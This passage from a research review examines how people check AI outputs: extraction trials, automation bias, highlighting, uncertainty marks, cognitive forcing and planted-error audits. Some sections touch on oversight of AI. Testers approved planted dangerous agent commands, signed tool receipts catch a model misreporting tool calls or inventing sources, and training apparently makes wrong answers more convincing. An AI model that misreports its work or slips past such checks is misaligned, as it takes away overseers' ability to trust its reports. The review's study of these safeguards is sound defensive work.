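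The unedited AI answers matched the reference for 121 of 130 scores, and all nine differences were small. The AI also found one pain score that the people had missed. Its prompt required a supporting extract for every value and allowed "Not documented" as an answer. Both rules should discourage invented values, and the AI invented none. But the researchers did not test a version without these rules, so their effect is unknown. The study also does not show whether a quick check would have caught any of the nine differences, because the researchers measured accuracy on the unedited answers.

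In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) made a better controlled comparison. Three junior doctors and a medical student each collected data on 20 patients, ten by searching the records and ten by correcting an AI's answers. The patients had a median of 279 notes each. With the AI's answers, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%.

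It is unclear whether the participants improved on the AI's answers, or by how much. The combination appeared to do much better than either people or the AI alone, but the AI's reported accuracy of 69% is an average over 12 variables, including three on which it scored zero because it returned no value. It averaged 92% on the other nine. The comparison with people used a different selection of variables and left out the rare ones.

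If the AI missed a value, nothing on the screen prompted the participants, which Neuse and colleagues list as a defect to fix. One clinician produced the reference answers alone. Neuse and colleagues report in their methods that when two participants agreed, their answer matched the reference 81% of the time, but in their discussion they say it always did. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be errors in the reference.

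The time saved depended on the variable. With the AI, the median time for the date of diagnosis fell from 65 seconds to 13. The time for smoking history, a prominent fact in most records, did not change significantly. Participants had fixed fields, links to the source and a purpose-built screen for both variables. If the presentation had produced the saving, the time should have fallen for both, so this suggests that the AI mainly saved participants from searching through the notes.

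### Why these trials cannot credit the schema

In every extraction study, people working with and without AI filled in the same fields, such as date of diagnosis, number of participants or pain score. The comparison therefore measures the effect of receiving the AI's answers. It cannot show whether the fields themselves made checking easier or harder.

In Ishikane and colleagues' trial, the AI worked under a strict JSON schema that required a theme, a time, a place, the people concerned and a summary of three to five points, among other fields. Both groups then completed the same web form. Nobody saw an unconstrained summary, so the trial provides no evidence that the schema accounted for any of the time saved.

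Sorting the studies by who wrote the draft and in what form shows which comparison is missing.

| | A person writes the draft | An AI writes the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Khoobi, Jorg, Melzig and their colleagues | None of these studies |
| Fixed fields | All of these studies | All except Melzig and colleagues |

To find out whether a form helps someone check an AI's answer, researchers would have to compare AI answers written with and without the form. The radiology studies compare human-written reports with and without a form, and the extraction studies compare forms filled in by people with forms filled in by AI. A time saving in the radiology studies would apply to AI drafts only if it did not depend on who wrote the draft, and typing time clearly does.

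The AI tools might hardly work without schemas. Neuse and colleagues' program splits hundreds of notes into batches, extracts values from each batch and merges them by fixed rules. It then uses the first answers to select further questions, skipping those about cancer for patients who never had it. Each step depends on answers with known names and types, so the schema is partly responsible for the draft that saved the participants so much searching. But software can store an answer in fields and display it as sentences, as SymGen does with basketball statistics, so the program's need for a schema doesn't determine what the reviewer should see.

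Pharmacists saved time for similar reasons in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. They checked 213 prescriptions with and without an AI, and the average time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes with it. The paper suggests that the AI saved them time by picking out the prescriptions that might contain a problem and by looking up the relevant drug information. Neither explanation involves the format of the AI's output.

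### Old models and newer results

Most of the models in these trials are well behind those on sale in late 2026. Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2023 and 2024. LEADS is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a 2023 model. But hospitals may keep using older or smaller models. Neuse and colleagues used only models they could run on their own computers, so that patient data stayed there, and they could not use some of the better-known ones for regulatory reasons.

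A more accurate model should increase the AI's share of the time saved, because reviewers can justify checking less when there are fewer errors. There is no comparable reason to expect the form's share to grow.

Some newer papers report the AI's accuracy without a human check, which at least indicates how many errors a reviewer would face. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics paper, the AI got 73% of items right on average, and no study was free of errors. It extracted 25% of cost figures wrongly but only 9% of patient characteristics, although it omitted patient characteristics more often than cost figures. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports 92% accuracy across 23 kinds of data but only 58% for the time between a patient's infection and the study.

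Such studies can overstate the time AI saves. The second paper compares about three and a half hours of AI work with about 32 hours of manual extraction, but the manual figure includes doing everything twice, and the comparison leaves out the time a person would need to check the AI's answers. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, five models took 11 to 63 seconds per report, while people took 120 seconds. Only gpt-oss:120b matched human accuracy on all tasks, within the researchers' preset margin. A hospital using any of the other four would also need time for review, which the study did not measure.

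*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol, posted in June, for another trial comparing people working with an AI to people working without one. The trial should give a more current estimate of the total time saved, but this kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of the form from that of the AI.

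## Do structured outputs make reviewers trust wrong answers?

Some structured aids make people accept more wrong answers. In the clearest case, an experiment used coloured highlights to link the facts in an answer to the facts in the question. People judged the highlighted answers faster but missed many more errors. No experiment has shown that schemas in general have this effect, and people often follow an AI's wrong answer even when it is a single number.

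### Highlighted answers

*HoT* ("highlighted chain of thought") describes a prompt that makes a model mark where its facts come from. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the facts needed to answer it. It then writes out its reasoning and puts the matching tag around each fact it reuses. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question. The prompt includes eight worked examples of the format, but nothing enforces the format, and smaller models sometimes got it wrong.

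The researchers took 120 tagged answers to arithmetic problems and to questions about short passages. Half of the answers were wrong. They made a second version of each answer by deleting the tags, which left the same words without highlights. Sixty-three students judged ten answers each and saw only one of the two versions. They had at most two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

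| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.83% | 72.21% |
| Wrong answers accepted (missed errors) | 45.17% | 27.79% |

Highlights raised acceptance of wrong answers by 17 percentage points and of correct answers by 6. As a result, people were worse at telling the two apart. They accepted correct answers 51 points more often than wrong ones without highlights, and 39 points more often with them.

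Scores varied widely between students. On wrong answers, the standard deviation was 30 points with highlights and 22 without, partly because each student judged only about five wrong answers. If the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The 6-point gain on correct answers could easily be due to chance.

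The scoring may have exaggerated the harm, but probably by only a few of the 17 points. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a rejection. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would raise their score on wrong answers and lower it on correct ones. The effect should be larger on correct answers, because a time-out changes the verdict only if the student would otherwise have accepted the answer, and students accepted correct answers far more often than wrong ones. But scores on correct answers differed by only 6 points. The rule could explain more of the 17 points if students ran out of time much more often on wrong answers than on correct ones.

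The answers came from five models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generation, which made mistakes on problems that current models solve easily. Newer models make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to spot.

### Correct links in wrong answers

*HoT* gives examples of wrong answers that people accepted. In one passage, an American football player kicks field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model highlighted the first two and answered that there were two. A reader who checked the highlights against the passage would have confirmed both kicks, but would have had to read the rest to find the third.

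In another example, a man has ¥90 towards a festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted all the right facts and worked out the club's share (¥84) but didn't subtract it, so it gave the amount he still needed as ¥330 instead of ¥246.

In both answers, the links are accurate and the error is in something no link covers. SymGen's labels could expose a mistake because the researchers had planted each error in the link itself. A link can make a miscopied value easier to find, but it does little to expose a missing fact or a faulty step, and it may still make the whole answer look checked.

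In a study by Zhou and colleagues, colour-coded solutions helped students find errors. But the students had to name the faulty step, so they could not stop after confirming that the numbers matched the question.

### What the highlights save and what they lose

Whether highlights raise the total share of correct verdicts depends on how often the model is right. If a is the share of correct answers, the change in percentage points is

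5.66a − 17.38(1 − a),

which is positive when a is above 17.38/23.04, or about 75%. Most models exceed that on easy tasks. The following table applies the measured rates to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time.

| | With highlights | Without highlights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 830 | 785 | 45 more |
| False alarms | 147 | 201 | 54 fewer |
| Missed errors | 22.6 | 13.9 | 8.7 more |
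| Review time | 788 minutes | 1,040 minutes | 252 minutes less |

The highlights improve total accuracy, but accepting every answer unread would score even higher. It would get 950 verdicts right and miss all 50 errors.

The highlights save about 29 minutes (252/8.7) for each extra missed error, so they lose time overall if a missed error takes longer than that to fix. This break-even figure leaves out the 54 false alarms avoided. If each of those would have taken five minutes to clear up, the figure rises to about an hour. But that benefit depends entirely on the 6-point gain, which could be due to chance.

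The calculation also uses times and acceptance rates from a set in which half the answers were wrong. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the real figures could differ substantially.

Asking for tags also made the models more accurate. On four arithmetic test sets, the average error rate of the five models fell from 12.5% to 9.8%, a reduction of about 22%. But the tags would have to prevent about 38% of the model's errors to bring missed errors back down to the level without highlights.

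### Citations and uncertainty marks

People may trust an answer that cites sources before looking at any of them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), visitors to a website asked their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, while others came at random from earlier queries. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

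Participants who checked a citation reported less trust in the answers. They may have found the citation irrelevant, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The experiment measured how much people said they trusted the answers, so it does not show how many wrong answers they would have accepted.

Even warnings can have this effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of displaying a model's uncertainty about its own answer. When the display marked individual tokens, people agreed with the AI more. When it marked relations within the answer, they did fewer web searches and checked fewer of the links provided. One possible reason is that marking a few words makes the unmarked ones look safe. In an AI-prefilled form, a warning beside two fields could likewise make the other fields look safe. The increase in agreement does not by itself show over-reliance,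 because agreeing with the AI is a problem only when it is wrong.

### How often people follow a wrong AI

Automation bias occurs even when an AI's output has no elaborate structure, so a study of a structured output has to show more than that people sometimes accept its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias in pathology, using an AI that gave a percentage and marked the detected cells on the image. Twenty-eight experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with the AI's estimate in view. In each round, they made half the estimates under a ten-second countdown.

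An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer, and in 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to a right one. The estimates still became more accurate on average. Without a countdown, their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points.

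Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. These figures are lower than the 45% of wrong answers that people accepted with highlights, but the denominators differ. The 560 assessments include all the cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If, for example, the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in 100 cases, the experts would have followed it in 38% of them. But estimates of this kind vary from day to day, so some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold without any AI.

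These reversals happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the estimates involved were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. Experts with more years of experience relied less on the AI.

AI marks can also make people look harder. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that imitated an AI's marks around suspected lumps. On X-rays with a correctly placed box, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes than without, and their gaze covered more of the lungs. Practice may account for some of the difference, because all three saw the boxes in the first session.

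One of the three readers did much worse than the others when the boxes were wrong. That reader was right on 2 of 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, compared with 7 of 12 without the box. The other two readers were each right on at least 10 of the 12 with the false box. An average over reviewers can hide one person who follows the AI in almost every case.

The choice of participants also affects whether a study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker when specialists did tasks close to their normal work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

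### Checking one field at a time

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like the trial team's review. Its 2,784 online participants had to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a sentence in a fixed template, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", above the source table. (Scopes are standard categories of emissions.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and based the errors on mistakes that language models had made with the same reports.

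| Error in the suggested value | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits, so the number is not in the table | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| A number that breaks the definitions on the screen | 31% |

Every suggestion had the right form, so all of them would have passed a schema check. People caught errors fairly well when they could compare the value with a cell in the table, but they missed most errors that required them to apply a definition. The trial reviewer needs that same kind of judgement to tell "analysed" from "randomised".

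That 31% may reflect poor understanding as well as over-trust. For one company, the AI suggested the correct value, but recognising this required knowing two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, so most rejected a correct answer, probably because they did not understand the definitions well enough. The experiment had no group that extracted the values without a suggestion, so we cannot tell how many of the mistakes the AI's suggestions caused.

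Participants also rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting took more effort. Half of them had to type the correct value after calling a suggestion wrong. This group missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so its total accuracy was no worse. In an AI-prefilled form, a reviewer can usually accept a value by doing nothing but has to find and type a replacement to change it. Such a form could therefore lead reviewers to miss more errors even if it doesn't increase their trust.

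Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This made no difference to how participants judged the next seven, so seeing three errors in a row did not make them more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones.

### The same labels as text and as a filled form

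One experiment varied how an AI's answer appeared on a form. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online annotators to label quotations from community conversations with themes such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". For the main set of quotations, about vaccination in New York, some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels either as a line of text under the quotation or already highlighted among the options on the form.

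| Condition | Average time per quotation |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54.3 seconds |
| Suggestions as text | 78 seconds |
| Suggestions as text, with a note that they came from an AI | 78.8 seconds |
| Suggestions already highlighted on the form | 66.2 seconds |

Suggestions saved no time, but annotators who saw them also had to rate their helpfulness, which added to the time measured. The last three rows are easier to compare with each other because annotators in all three gave that rating. Pre-filling the form saved about 12 seconds compared with showing the same labels as text.

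Suggestions in every format strongly affected the labels annotators chose. Each quotation had five annotators, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the format. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with the prefilled form, the highest of any format. Annotators who saw suggestions were also more confident, although they did no better on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

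Most of this shift came from seeing the AI's labels. The prefilled form may have added to it, but the format made much less difference than having suggestions did. The themes are also open to interpretation, so adopting the AI's label is not necessarily an error.

The shift can still make an organisation's AI look more accurate than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing its labels with those of the annotators. It scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. A company that estimates its AI's error rate from reviewers' corrections will also overrate the AI, because it counts every error they miss as a correct value. If it then tells reviewers that the AI is nearly always right, they have a reason to check even less.

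### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, often ask for permission in a fixed format. A prompt shows the command the agent wants to run, and the user approves or rejects it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone does not prove over-reliance. Suppose 3 of every 100 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would reject those 3 and approve 97%. A reviewer who rejected 3 at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only 3% of the harmful ones. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

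Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. But this is weak evidence that the short, fixed format of a permission request makes them careless, because people can reject a sensible plan when they prefer another approach, and they have less reason to reject a routine command.

The company also ran a test with a known right answer. An outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

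The testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which is strong evidence of poor checking, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. The test also did not compare formats, since all the testers saw the same kind of prompt. The format may matter less than the long run of harmless requests before the dangerous one, although a fixed format may make such a run easier to approve by habit because each request looks like the one before.

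### Does a "passed validation" mark raise trust?

A reviewer should trust a record somewhat more after it passes useful checks. Suppose 10% of records are wrong, and the rules reject 40% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Of every 1,000 records, 900 correct and 60 wrong ones pass, so the error rate among passing records is 6.25%.

A reviewer may wrongly take the mark as a sign that the values match the source. In Lijo's model, with the same costs as before, the best checking time at an error rate of 6.25% is ten minutes. A reviewer who believes that only 1% of marked records are wrong stops after less than one minute and leaves 5.3% of those records wrong instead of 0.85%. The trial record with a false total of 398 and arms of 199 and 199 would carry the mark because its numbers add up. If software sends every failed record back to the model until it passes, every record that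 reaches the reviewer has the mark, so the mark cannot help anyone decide which ones to check.

AI reviewers seem to give false assurances too much weight. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. These false notes lowered the share of flaws detected by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others, compared with true notes about the same operations.

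False alarms, which stated that an existing check was missing, never significantly lowered accuracy. The models often searched for the check and found it. Unlike an assurance, which suggests that there is nothing left to find, an alarm gives a reviewer something to look for. This could apply to people too, but Liu and Gao tested only models.

The closest evidence from people concerns AI-written material that a human had checked, rather than structured outputs. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied an economics course at a British university that gave students AI-written study guides, podcasts and lists of common questions. A named tutor had checked these against the course documents and corrected them, and each carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified". In informal interviews and feedback, 36 students described the label as a reason to use material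 they might otherwise have doubted, but not as a reason to stop checking it.

That is mildly reassuring, but people are poor judges of how carefully they check. The label was also accurate, since a tutor had corrected the material. Dang and Nguyen argue that the label's value as a signal depends on the tutor's relationship with the students, which a mark from software would lack. No student saw the same material without the label, and the researchers planted no errors. Measuring the effect of a "passed validation" mark would require showing people the same wrong answers with and without it and counting how many they accepted.

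## Which designs keep reviewers checking?

The best-supported design shows the source passage beside each value, which made checking faster or more accurate in some experiments. Making people think before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but it takes time and did not raise overall accuracy in the main experiment. Marking where a model is unsure has done little to direct people to its errors.

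### Fields that may stay empty

Three changed lines in the trial schema let the model report that the total, the arm sizes or the outcome is missing:

```
"total_randomised": {"type": ["integer", "null"]},
"arm_sizes": {"type": ["array", "null"], "items": {"type": "integer"}},
"primary_outcome": {"enum": ["death", "relapse", "symptom score",
                             "quality of life", "other", "not stated"]}
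```

All fields stay required, so the model has to write null or "not stated" instead of skipping a field. The sum rule must also change so that it runs only when the record contains both the total and the arm sizes.

A schema that lets the model return null stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing values in Usman's tests, but not the open-weight models. The change takes almost no work, but it makes the reviewer's check harder. The reviewer can check a number against one sentence, but must read the whole report to confirm that it never gives the number randomised. If the model leaves a field empty by mistake and the reviewer accepts it, the error is now an omission instead of an invented value. The team could have software search the report for "randomised" whenever the total is null and show the reviewer any sentences it finds.

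### A quotation for each value

The trial record has a single quotation for all its numbers. The team could instead pair every value with its own:

```
"total_randomised": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "value": {"type": ["integer", "null"]},
    "quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["value", "quote"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

*Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a working program with a similar schema. The program uses GPT-5.6 to ask students critical questions about their essays, and each question has an excerpt field that may be null. The server checks that every excerpt occurs word for word in the essay and silently drops any that does not. Dropping the excerpt suits a writing tool because the question still makes sense without it. In a trial record, however, a quotation that fails the check is a reason to doubt the value, so the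 reviewer should see the failure.

The check only compares strings of characters. Suppose the model enters 398 as the number randomised and quotes "analysed 398". The quotation passes because those words are in the report. The record would also pass a stricter rule that could require the value to appear inside the quotation. Neither rule detects that "analysed" does not mean "randomised". A person or another model has to judge whether a real quotation supports a value.

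The quotation makes that decision easier only if it includes enough context. A model can satisfy both rules by quoting just "398", which doesn't help the reviewer decide, so the software should display the whole sentence around each quotation.

The best evidence from studies with people is on source links, which serve a similar purpose to quotations. The links made checking faster for basketball summaries, and faster and more accurate for medical notes, but the highlights in the *HoT* experiment led people to accept more wrong answers. Neither quotations nor those highlights show reviewers which facts the model left out.

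### Receipts for values from software

Some values come from a software call rather than a document. An agent might report that a trial registry lists 421 participants, but the reviewer cannot tell from the answer whether the agent searched the registry. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that software keep a receipt for each call.

The program that carries out the model's request writes a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, the number of results, the main facts in them, and fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model has no access to, so the model cannot forge one. In its answer, the model labels each claim as direct tool output, an inference, an absence of results or one of three other types, and cites the receipt behind it. Software then compares each claim with its receipt. If the model reports five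 emails but the receipt records three, the software flags the claim. If the model reports that it found nothing, the software checks that the receipt records zero results, so there is some evidence for an empty field too.

Basu tested this on 1,800 synthetic answers, of which 1,200 contained one of six kinds of planted error. The method caught 91% of the errors, flagged 4% of the clean answers, and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The 91% does not match the paper's results by error type, which range from 78% for invented sources to 94% for invented tool calls. The six groups are of equal size, and their average is 87%. Both figures are well above the 68% caught by the best alternative in the comparison.

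Errors are rarer in ordinary use than in this benchmark. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a method with these rates would flag about 46 of them and 38 correct ones, so nearly half of the flagged answers would be correct.

A receipt proves only that the registry returned 421, not that the registry is right or that the model looked up the right trial. Inferences presented as facts are also harder to catch (82%), partly because the software relies on the model to label its own inferences as inferences. Basu argues that the resulting trust labels help users decide what to believe, but did not test them on users. In the benchmark, 98.7% of answers with the top label, "Fully Verified", were correct. A reviewer could still read too much into that label, as with any "passed validation" mark.

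### Marks of uncertainty

A mark on a doubtful word or field can direct a reviewer to an error only if the model's uncertainty tends to be higher where its output is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested three kinds of mark on 192 online participants. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, half of whose answers were wrong. Every group saw the same answers, and only the marks differed.

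| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One uncertainty score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A diagram with a score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shading on words with a low probability | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Shaded words raised acceptance by about six points whether the answer was right or wrong, so they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Another table in the paper shows a larger rise for wrong answers, from 47% to 58%. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and neither accuracy nor time differed significantly. People who saw the diagram opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without marks. Their accuracy was about the same, possibly because checking did not help much with questions this hard.

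In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half the advice was wrong. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
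| Reminder to verify the answer | 71% | 44% |
| Argument given, answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance. But people also seemed to follow good advice less often, although that drop could be due to chance. They took longer than with plain advice and rated the advice less accurate and less helpful. The highlights apparently made people warier of everything the model wrote.

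A one-sentence reminder did better than the highlights. It was the only design that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. The evidence is weak, because this was one significant result among twelve such comparisons and it did not recur when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The logic test also used only two questions. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

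The amount of marking matters too. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) asked programmers about ways to mark uncertainty in AI-written code. Many thought a single mark for a whole block would not help them find errors. Some found marks on individual tokens more useful, but one did not want to face "a sea of color".

The underlying problem is probably that models often assign high confidence to their mistakes. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by three measures of a model's confidence and had a language model reword the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If low confidence pointed to errors, rewording only those answers should have helped AI raters most. But in most cases, rewording either all the answers or none worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that confuses "analysed" with "randomised" may likewise give 398 a high probability,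 in which case no mark would appear.

### Adding evidence from outside the answer

That test was part of a wider study of error verifiability, which is how well an answer's justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Among the seven models that Zhu and colleagues compared, the most accurate tended to score lowest on verifiability, mainly because raters were worse at spotting those models' wrong answers.

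Training may contribute to this. Zhu and colleagues compared one small model, Tulu 3.1, before and after a stage that trains it to write answers people prefer. Raters judged answers to school mathematics problems first without a justification and then with one. Of the wrong answers they had accepted at first, they rejected 72% after seeing the justification when the answers came from the earlier version of the model, and 60% when they came from the later version. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes wrong answers sound more convincing.

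Neither numbered steps nor formal or plainer language brought consistent improvement. Plainer language lowered the score on school mathematics by 0.058 to 0.080 for all three models tested. Only added information helped, and it had to suit the subject. Pointing out disagreements with other attempts helped with mathematics but not consistently with factual questions, which needed fact checks from a stronger model. The scores came only from AI raters, so the benefit to people is still a guess.

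The trial team could apply the same idea by having a second model fill in the record independently and marking each field where the two differ. Seeing both 398 and 421 gives a reviewer a specific discrepancy to resolve, which is more useful than a general warning. But if both models mistakenly copy the number analysed, the field won't be marked.

Different models seem to notice different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up when a team combines several systems' output.

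### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three versions: people chose an answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. The table shows how well people identified it themselves.

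| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, so the 19-point gain on meals it got wrong implies a loss of about 5 points on meals it got right. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

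People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, though those differences could be due to chance. Participants who coped best with the AI's mistakes tended to like and trust the system less. A team that chooses its review screen based on reviewers' preferences may therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

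The waiting version adds 30 seconds to every item by design, though Buçinca and colleagues did not list time among their measures. If 5% of items are wrong and waiting reduces missed errors by 16 percentage points, the average for the three versions, reviewers would wait 50 minutes per 100 items and catch 0.8 more errors. That is about an hour of waiting for each additional error caught, which is worthwhile for a drug trial but not for sorting customer messages.

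Extraction would take much longer if reviewers had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, because they would have to find every value in the report themselves, and that search is most of the work the AI saves. The trial team could ask reviewers to decide first only on the primary outcome, which requires judgement and little searching.

Later studies are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs did worst with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In Bo and colleagues' study, all participants decided before seeing the AI's advice, but with plain advice they still switched to its wrong answer in 56% of the disagreements. Advice that left out the answer lowered that figure, but in the bean-counting task people spent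 nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists' final estimates moved toward the AI's whether that made them better or worse, and moved further under time pressure. However, the pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, which is too long a gap to properly test deciding first.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions instead of delays in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither. Over-reliance was lowest with the assumption questions alone and highest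 with the what-if questions alone. Only the difference between those two groups was significant, so the raw results do not show that either kind of question is better than none. Participants reported similar effort in all four groups and found the what-if questions more helpful.

The paper's adjusted analysis seems to contradict its raw results. It reports that questions about assumptions made accurate feedback *less* likely than no questions did (odds ratio 0.45). But this analysis exactly reverses the raw order of all four groups, and it makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, although people did worse on them. The simplest explanation is that the analysis mistakenly modeled the odds of inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the questions about assumptions did help compared with no questions, but confirming this would require a correction from Ghosh and colleagues.

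People can also get past a forcing step without thinking. Students using *Prober.ai* must defend their argument before they receive advice, but in an early version they could get past this step by typing a single character. The program now checks for at least 18 words, a reasoning word such as "because", and some overlap with the question. The safeguard can be simpler when reviewers are checking a data record, because software can compare their first answers with the final record and identify anyone who answers at random.

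### Planted errors

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Planting known errors among the real items makes errors more common and shows how many the reviewer catches.

Airports already test baggage screeners with software that projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Screeners who spot a projected weapon learn at once that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training. That gives them a personal reason to keep searching.

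Planted errors also make it possible to estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. Suppose we add 40 fields with planted errors to the earlier example of 400 fields with 20 real errors. If the reviewer catches 28 of the 40 planted errors (70%) and 14 real ones, the estimated number of real errors is 14/0.70 = 20, so six were missed. With only 40 planted errors, the 70% could be off by about 14 points either way, so the number missed could be anywhere from about three to eleven. The reviewer also has 10% more fields to check, and software must remove every planted error before anyone uses the records.

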